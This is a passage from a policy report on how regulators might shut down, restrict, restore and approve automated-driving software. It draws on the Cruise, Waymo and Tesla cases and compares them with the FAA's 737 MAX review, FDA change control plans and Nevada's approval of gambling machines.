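Companies supply most of this information, and a trigger would give them a reason to withhold it. Cruise left the dragging out of both its one-day and ten-day crash reports to NHTSA, although it had given the agency a full video before filing the first. It paid a $1.5 million penalty and added missing details to four reports about other, less serious crashes. Cruise omitted all these details when a report could not automatically stop its fleet. With a trigger, a company one incident short of the limit would have much more to gain from leaving something out.

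Reports from outsiders would make it harder for companies to cheat. Since July 2026, a Californian police officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic law has been able to issue a notice, which the company must pass to the DMV within 72 hours. The officer leaves the notice in the car after a traffic stop, but if the car wasn't stopped, the DMV gets its own copy. Better recordings would also help, because California requires each car to keep sensor data from the 30 seconds before a collision, and Cruise's most serious error came after one. In Europe, the monthly reports Tesla sends to RDW could also be used to trigger a switch-off, though RDW would still be relying on the company's own information.

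Outsiders can deliberately set off an automatic shutdown, however. In 2023 activists stopped driverless cars in San Francisco by placing traffic cones on their bonnets. If a shutdown rule had counted each stopped car as an incident, a few people could have disabled a whole fleet.

### Losing a feature that prevents crashes

Whether a mistaken shutdown does harm depends on how safely people drive without the feature. The feature normally has two incidents a month, and a bad update that triples the rate raises that to six. If people would have four a month over the same distance without the feature, a mistaken shutdown would add two a month and a justified one would prevent two. With 58% of shutdowns mistaken, the five-incident rule would then cause more incidents than it prevented, assuming that all shutdowns last equally long. If people would have only two incidents a month without the feature,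 a mistaken shutdown would add none and a justified one would prevent four a month.

Automatic switch-off suits convenience features better than emergency systems. American research cited by ETSC found little evidence that partial automation prevents crashes, so losing hands-free steering for a month would probably cause few extra deaths. Automatic emergency braking, however, acts when the driver has failed to brake. When Tesla disabled it on some cars in October 2021, false braking was the more immediate danger, but a long shutdown could have been worse than the fault.

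Brakes and other basic controls have to stay on however many problems are reported. At most, the manufacturer could switch off an optional mode that triggers the fault, if it knows which one.

### Switching off a moving car

A sudden shutdown can cause a crash. In October 2021 a rounding error caused the software in a test car from Pony.ai, another driverless car company, to flag the car's position as wrong. The driving system shut down, and within 2.5 seconds the car hit a street sign. The DMV withdrew the company's driverless permit. If an official command shut down a whole fleet in the same way, many cars could crash at once.

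The British Act describes a safer handover for cars with a person who can take over. The car must give a warning the person can perceive, keep driving safely while they prepare, and alert them again when that time runs out. If they still don't take over, the car must deal with that safely. The Act requires this for ordinary handovers, but a remote shutdown could use the same procedure. For a driver-assistance system, it would usually be simpler to let the current trip finish and disable the feature before the next one.

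A car with nobody at the wheel has to park itself or wait for help. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo cars stopped in the road because the traffic signals had gone out. City transport officials said earlier unplanned stops had lasted from minutes to hours. Stopping 3,000 cars where they stood could block ambulances and leave passengers in dangerous places. When a driving feature is withdrawn, cars should normally take no new trips but finish their current ones or reach a safe place to park, unless the fault makes even that too dangerous.

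### Getting the feature back

A month without incidents does not show that a feature is safe if the feature was switched off for that month. The company has to show that it has found the cause, that the repair works in tests that recreate the failure, and that the repair has not broken anything else. During its suspension, Cruise could still gather such evidence by testing on public roads with a safety driver. Once a company has shown that the repair works, it could restore the feature through a staged rollout.

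If an update caused the problem, restoring the previous version may be faster than waiting for a repair. But a rule based on incident counts provides no way to determine whether the update caused the incidents. If the incident rate was already rising before the release, the old software may be just as dangerous.

A mistaken shutdown should end quickly. California's 21-day limit applies only to the hearing, and the suspension can continue afterwards. It would make sense to limit an automatic shutdown itself to a shorter period, such as seven days, after which the feature would return unless an official had found a reason to keep it off.

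Owners also need to know what they are entitled to when a feature is switched off. Someone who pays for automated driving on motorways and loses it for six months has lost something of value, even if the car still drives normally. The rule in force during the Cruise case required the company to tell all owners of its automated vehicles why the DMV had suspended the permit, but did not entitle them to a refund. Refunds would be fair and would give manufacturers a reason to test more carefully, but they would also make false alarms more expensive. If 400,000 owners each paid $50 a month, refunds for a one-month shutdown would cost the company $20 million, and it would probably go to court over any count it disputed.

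### The security of a remote off switch

In September 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed banning certain Chinese and Russian technology from connected cars, warning in the Federal Register that the technology could allow "remote access and manipulation" of cars in America. An official off switch would also allow remote control, and it would have to work on a whole fleet at once. An attacker who took it over could disable thousands of cars, perhaps during an evacuation.

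Manufacturers can already send software to their cars, so a shutdown doesn't require a second channel. Officials can use the existing one by instructing the company instead of sending commands to the cars themselves. Under California's emergency rules, fire or police officials can tell a company to keep its driverless cars out of an area, and the company has two minutes to instruct its fleet. The British suspension works similarly, with the minister sending a notice to the company.

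This arrangement leaves the risk of a forged order. A company can reduce it by checking each order with a known official and requiring two employees to approve the command. Cars can also be designed to accept only commands that disable an optional function, and only when parked. A false command would then annoy owners but not make cars stop on a motorway. A real shutdown would also have to wait until each car parked, so a rule would need an exception for faults that make the rest of the journey dangerous.

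### Narrower measures

Switching a feature off everywhere is often more than the problem requires. Since April 2026, the California DMV has been able to restrict a company's fleet size, operating area, road types, hours, speed or use in bad weather, or require a safety driver. In Britain, the minister will be able to vary an authorisation temporarily instead of suspending it, once those powers are in force.

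The right restriction depends on what caused the safety problem. Halving Cruise's fleet in August 2023 probably reduced the number of blocked streets, but it did not make the remaining cars safer, and one of them dragged the pedestrian two months later. A lower speed limit would not have prevented the dragging, because the car was moving at only about 7 miles per hour. Requiring safety drivers might have helped, since a person at the wheel could have kept the car still after the impact.

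For Waymo's school-bus fault, limiting hours would have worked better than switching off the whole fleet, which would also have stopped night-time trips that involved no school buses. If Waymo's twelve citations were spread evenly over seven weeks, a five-incident rule would have taken effect in mid-October, about three weeks after the first citation. Keeping the cars off the roads when school buses run would then have removed most of the danger until the correction arrived in November. For Autopilot, where NHTSA's concern was misuse by drivers, Tesla could have limited the steering function to controlled-access highways until it had shown that its new warnings worked.

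Officials can choose a narrow restriction only if they know roughly what is wrong. In the first days after a serious crash, officials and the company may not know this yet. A broad restriction is easier to justify then, provided officials narrow it as the investigation finds the cause. An automatic rule could require safety drivers or lower speeds at first, and leave a complete shutdown to an official who has seen the evidence.

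## What do aviation, medical devices and gambling machines show about official control of software releases?

In several other industries, officials already have to judge software mostly on evidence from the company that wrote it. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves changes to an airliner's flight controls, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises changes to medical devices, and Nevada approves changes to gambling machines. The three systems differ greatly in who does the testing and how long a release takes.

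### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX has larger engines than the previous model, mounted higher and farther forward. Without correction, the engines would make the control column feel lighter than the rules allow near a stall or in tight manoeuvres. Boeing corrected this with software called MCAS, which moves part of the tail to push the nose down when the wings meet the air at too steep an angle.

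The original version of MCAS relied on a single sensor. A false reading activated it on Lion Air flight 610 on 29 October 2018 and on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 on 10 March 2019. Whenever the pilots used their trim switch to correct the plane, MCAS could push the nose down again five seconds later. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

Nine days after the first crash, the FAA ordered crews to use a revised emergency procedure. It also told Boeing to change the software, but the planes kept flying with the old version while Boeing worked on the new one. The FAA grounded them three days after the second crash and lifted the ban on 18 November 2020, 20 months later. The FAA (2020) reports that the review took more than 22 months in total, so the work had begun before the second crash.

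The Boeing 737 MAX needed its MCAS software to meet the rules on how the controls feel, so the FAA could only leave the function on or ground the plane. Regulators have an easier choice with an optional driving feature, because owners can still drive the car without it.

More than 40 FAA staff worked full time on the review, which took over 60,000 hours. The agency ran only about 50 hours of its own flight and simulator tests and analysed more than 4,000 hours of Boeing's, so the manufacturer did about 99% of the testing even in this unusually intense review.

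Boeing's new MCAS software compares readings from two sensors and ignores one that differs from the other by more than 5.5 degrees. It acts only once each time the angle becomes too steep, and it stops while the pilots can still raise the nose with the control column. Boeing first focused on when MCAS should activate and reset, but the FAA then looked at the larger system around it. Together they found an extremely unlikely computer fault that would have required the pilots to react quickly, so Boeing added a check between the flight computers. Boeing also had to separate wires that ran too close together.

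Other work also took time. Boeing wrote or revised eight cockpit procedures, and authorities and airline crews from the United States, Canada, Brazil and the European Union evaluated the new pilot training until late September 2020. The FAA then took public comments on the training requirements until 2 November. A board of experts who had not worked on the original certification also reviewed Boeing's changes.

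The long review therefore found at least one hazard that had not caused either crash. It cost Boeing and the airlines a lot of money, but nobody flew on the old software during those 20 months. In the four months between the two crashes, passengers were exposed to the fault while the repair was pending. People would be similarly exposed if a faulty car feature stayed on during a review.

### How delegation weakened the first approval

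The 737 MAX had official approval when it crashed. American law lets the FAA delegate certification work to a manufacturer's employees, and Boeing staff made many of the original findings that the plane met the rules. *FAA lifts ban on Boeing 737 Max after deadly crashes* (Laris, Aratani and Duncan, 2020) reported that investigators pointed to lax government oversight and problems during certification.

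Delegation saves an authority work, but it leaves fewer people outside the company who understand how the parts fit together. The authority then depends on the company to point out important changes. During development, Boeing expanded MCAS to act at low speeds as well. In a 2021 settlement with the US Justice Department, the company admitted that two employees had given misleading information about this expansion to the FAA staff responsible for pilot training.

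For the second review, the FAA kept every decision on whether the MCAS changes met the rules. According to the FAA's *737 MAX Timeline* (2020), it also kept the job of certifying each new MAX built since the grounding, after inspecting each plane in person. European car regulators face a similar risk when they let a manufacturer decide whether an update affects an approval.

### Approving future changes in advance

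A company that sells a medical device in the United States generally needs new FDA authorisation for a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. This is awkward for software that learns from data, which the company may want to retrain often. Under a predetermined change control plan, the FDA reviews a range of future changes along with the device. The company can then release updates within that range without a new application.

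The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), reissued in August 2025, describes how to write such a plan. The plan lists the intended changes and explains how the company will collect data, retrain the software, test it and release it. It also assesses the benefits and risks, including how one change might affect another. The FDA recommends limiting the plan to a small number of specific changes that the company can test.

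The company sets the pass marks in advance. If an update fails and the company can't trace the failure to something unrelated to the plan, it must not release the update. It also can't switch to a different test. In one of the FDA's examples, a company retrains software that recommends ventilator settings, as its plan allows, but has to judge the results against a different standard than the plan's, so it would need a new application. Selling a device that departs from its plan is generally illegal, and the FDA can have the device seized.

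### What a plan for lane keeping might look like

In one of the FDA's examples, hospital software sounds an alarm when a patient's condition becomes unstable. The company may retrain the software to give fewer false alarms, provided it still detects almost as many real emergencies as the original version. Lane keeping involves a similar trade-off. Frequent needless requests to take over annoy the driver, but too few requests may let the car drift out of its lane.

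Suppose the approved version stays within a metre of the lane's centre in 99% of runs on a set of difficult test roads. The manufacturer wants to retrain the neural network that detects lane markings on more video of worn paint, so that it makes fewer needless requests. The plan would allow this change only for the same cameras and types of road. It would not allow changes to the maximum speed or to how the car monitors its driver.

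The engineers who train the network must not see the test roads, or they could tune it to pass. The new version would have to make significantly fewer needless requests, and the tests would have to show with 95% confidence that it fails in less than 1.5% of runs. In 5,000 runs, that allows at most 60 failures.

A version that fails as often as the original would average 50 failures and pass about 93% of the time, while one that fails twice as often would average 100 and almost never pass. With only 500 runs, the limit would be two failures, and a version as good as the original would be rejected about seven times in eight.

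The company should compare each version with the original as well as with the previous one, as the FDA recommends. If each update could have a failure rate half a percentage point higher than the last and still pass the test, five updates could raise the rate from 1% to 3.5%.

The plan also has to account for drivers, who may pay less attention to the road if they get fewer requests. The company should therefore test the new version with ordinary drivers before releasing it. It could then release the update in stages, with a rule for returning cars to the old version if too many leave their lanes. The FDA asks companies to consider similar monitoring and whether they need criteria for a rollback.

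A version that started lane changes on its own would need a new approval. So would one that worked on unmarked roads, even if the manufacturer discovered this ability by accident. In the FDA's hospital example, the retrained software turns out to predict an emergency before it begins, and the company must submit a new application before offering that function.

A plan of this kind would easily have stopped Tesla's "rolling stop", since no sensible authority would have put it on the list of permitted changes. It might not have caught Volvo's brake fault. The FDA expects tests to cover functions that a change might affect, even if the company did not mean to alter them, but Volvo's tests would have revealed the fault only if they had included a long descent in which the driver did not touch the brake. The FDA does not examine each update covered by the plan before it is released, so a gap in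 the tests can remain from one version to the next.

### Nevada's checks on gambling machines

Nevada, by contrast, reviews most changes individually. Under the Nevada Gaming Commission's *Regulation 14* (2026), a manufacturer needs written approval before it modifies a gambling machine. The rule covers any change to the software that determines wins and losses, pays out money, keeps the accounts or detects errors. Artwork and sound are exempt unless players need them to understand the game.

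An independent laboratory normally tests the change first. It can't have a financial interest in any manufacturer or help design the machines, and the state's Gaming Control Board must approve its test methods. The laboratory must tell the board immediately if a manufacturer tries to influence it improperly. Manufacturers are still its customers, so it has some reason to keep them happy, but it is more independent than the Boeing employees who judged their own company's plane.

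The board can take a machine apart or require a field test in a casino. The normal 180-day limit for a field test is a maximum, not a minimum. The manufacturer may not change the machine again during the test without permission, so the results apply to a known version.

The Nevada Gaming Control Board charges a manufacturer $1,800 per component for the first four hours of reviewing a modification, and $200 an hour after that, according to its *Gaming Device Submission Instructions* (2026). The manufacturer must keep enough money in an account to cover the review, and the board stops work if the balance runs too low. Such an account would have prevented a dispute like the one between Tesla and RDW over the bill.

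Official approval of slot machines takes time. Nevada's governor complained of a backlog, according to IC360's *Nevada Gaming Commission Unveils Streamlined Approval Process for Gaming Technology*. The state's gaming board then set a 45-day target for evaluating new machines that need no field test or physical inspection, according to Vixio's *Nevada Issues New Guidelines For Gaming Technology Approvals*. In an emergency, the board's chair can orally approve a change to prevent cheating or a malfunction, and the manufacturer then has 15 days to submit a written application.

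Online gambling systems also have a faster route for changes with no regulatory effect, such as a redesigned menu or a more efficient database. The manufacturer notifies the board, releases the update and submits the full application, with a laboratory certificate, within 180 days. A similar route for cars would need care, because Jeep's manufacturer could easily have used it for the faulty patch.

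Nevada inspectors can also check which software a machine is running. They can calculate the installed software's digital signature, here a short code calculated from the software file that changes if anyone alters the file, and compare it with that of the approved version. Under Nevada Revised Statutes' *NRS 463.305* (2020), anyone who operates a machine with an unapproved significant modification faces disciplinary action. The chair can also revoke an approval, and the revocation stays in force during an appeal.

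Car regulators could use the same technique. The identification numbers under UN Regulation 156 can stay the same when the steering code changes, but a signature would change. Signatures would also help NHTSA find out which cars have received a repair. Nevada's instructions refer to an old method called SHA-1. In 2017, researchers produced two different files with the same SHA-1 signature, so a car regulator should choose a newer method. A matching signature shows only that the car has the approved software, which may still be faulty.

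### How the three systems compare

| | FAA and the 737 MAX | FDA change control plan | Nevada gambling machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Boeing, with FAA analysis and some FAA tests | The manufacturer, using methods the FDA has reviewed | An independent laboratory, then the state board if needed |
| What counts as a significant change | One with an appreciable effect on airworthiness | One that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness | Any change to software that affects the result of a wager |
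| Speed | 20 months from grounding to clearance | No wait for the FDA if the update stays within the plan | Target of 45 days for new machines without a field test or inspection |
| Urgent fixes | Emergency orders to crews, then grounding | Release without a new application if the plan covers the fix | Oral approval, with a written application within 15 days |
| Checks after release | Inspection of new planes and of airlines' procedures | Monitoring by the manufacturer | Signatures, inspections and revocation |

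Nevada has the clearest test for a significant change, because a manufacturer knows whether it has altered the software that controls payouts. The FAA and the FDA ask about a change's effect, which is more relevant but harder to judge. A car regulator could combine the two by requiring a review whenever a manufacturer changes braking or steering code, or makes another change that might affect those systems. The first rule would have required a review of Volvo's camera repair, but the Jeep patch would have been reviewed only if someone had judged that it might affect braking or steering.

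Nevada's oral approval is a useful model for urgent repairs because an official can approve a repair immediately and examine the details later. It works only if someone with enough technical knowledge is available when the manufacturer calls. A manufacturer might prefer to release the repair first and report it within hours, especially during an attack on its cars.

### How far the comparison with cars holds

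NHTSA's 2016 policy considered aviation as a model because the FAA already approved complex, software-driven products such as autopilots before they went into use. NHTSA thought official approval might help the public accept automated cars, but it did not endorse the approach and worried that a long review could delay production.

The 737 MAX review gives only limited support to the R Street Institute's warning that approval on this model could take years, because the review followed two fatal crashes and grew to cover wiring, training and maintenance as well as software. Nevada's 45-day target shows that approval can be much quicker when officials examine a narrower product against established standards. The FAA had approved the 737 MAX before either crash, so approval also guarantees less public confidence than NHTSA hoped.

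Some aviation checks are impractical for cars because car fleets are much larger. Business Traveler USA's *FAA Lifts Ban on 737 Max* (2020) reports that Boeing had about 450 MAX jets waiting for delivery when the FAA lifted the ban. Inspecting each one in person was manageable. Tesla's Autopilot recall covered more than two million cars, so even an hour's inspection of each would have occupied about 1,000 people for a year. Checking signatures remotely would take far less work.

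But a large fleet also lets a staged rollout gather evidence far faster for cars than it could for airliners. An airliner carries far more people than a car, so a fault in even a small first stage could kill hundreds. A long review is therefore easier to justify before the first flight than before the first stage of a car update.

Car software also changes too often for reviews on the scale of the 737 MAX's. The 60,000 hours in that review equal 30 years of work for one person at 2,000 hours a year. If a manufacturer released one major driving update a month, an authority would need about 360 full-time staff to examine that company's updates as thoroughly. Most updates would need much less work. The FDA's plan handles frequent updates better because officials do most of their work once, but they see less of the later changes.

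Professional operators make approval more effective in aviation. All US airline pilots had to complete special training before flying the MAX again, and the FAA reviewed each airline's training programme. The FAA's *N 8900.570* also required inspectors to evaluate the airlines' procedures for returning the planes to service. A car owner, by contrast, may install an update overnight and drive the next morning without reading the release notes. Waymo is more like an airline, since it controls every car in its fleet and trains its own staff.

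Even trained pilots had been unable to manage the MCAS failures, so in the second review the FAA insisted that safe flight must not depend on how quickly the crew carried out an emergency procedure. Driver-assistance systems cannot fully meet that standard, because they rely on the driver to notice mistakes and correct them in time. An authority could still apply the standard to particular faults, for example by requiring that a single bad sensor reading never cause a sharp turn that an ordinary driver could not stop.

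Aviation and gambling offer the least help with learned software. Engineers can write down exactly when MCAS should act and trace that rule to the code. A slot machine's results are random, but a mathematician can calculate its average payout, which in Nevada must be at least 75% of the money wagered. But nobody can calculate how often a neural network will misread lane markings across all the roads it might encounter. Nevada's regulation also states that approval of a gambling device "does not constitute certification of the device's safety".

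The FDA's approach fits learned software better because it judges each version by its performance on data kept out of training. But the hospital software in its example reads a few known signals, such as heart rhythm and blood pressure, from patients in intensive care. A car meets snow, roadworks and other drivers' mistakes, so its test data will leave out more of the conditions it faces in use. A car maker would therefore need tighter limits on what a plan covers, and evidence from each stage of the rollout as well as from tests before release.
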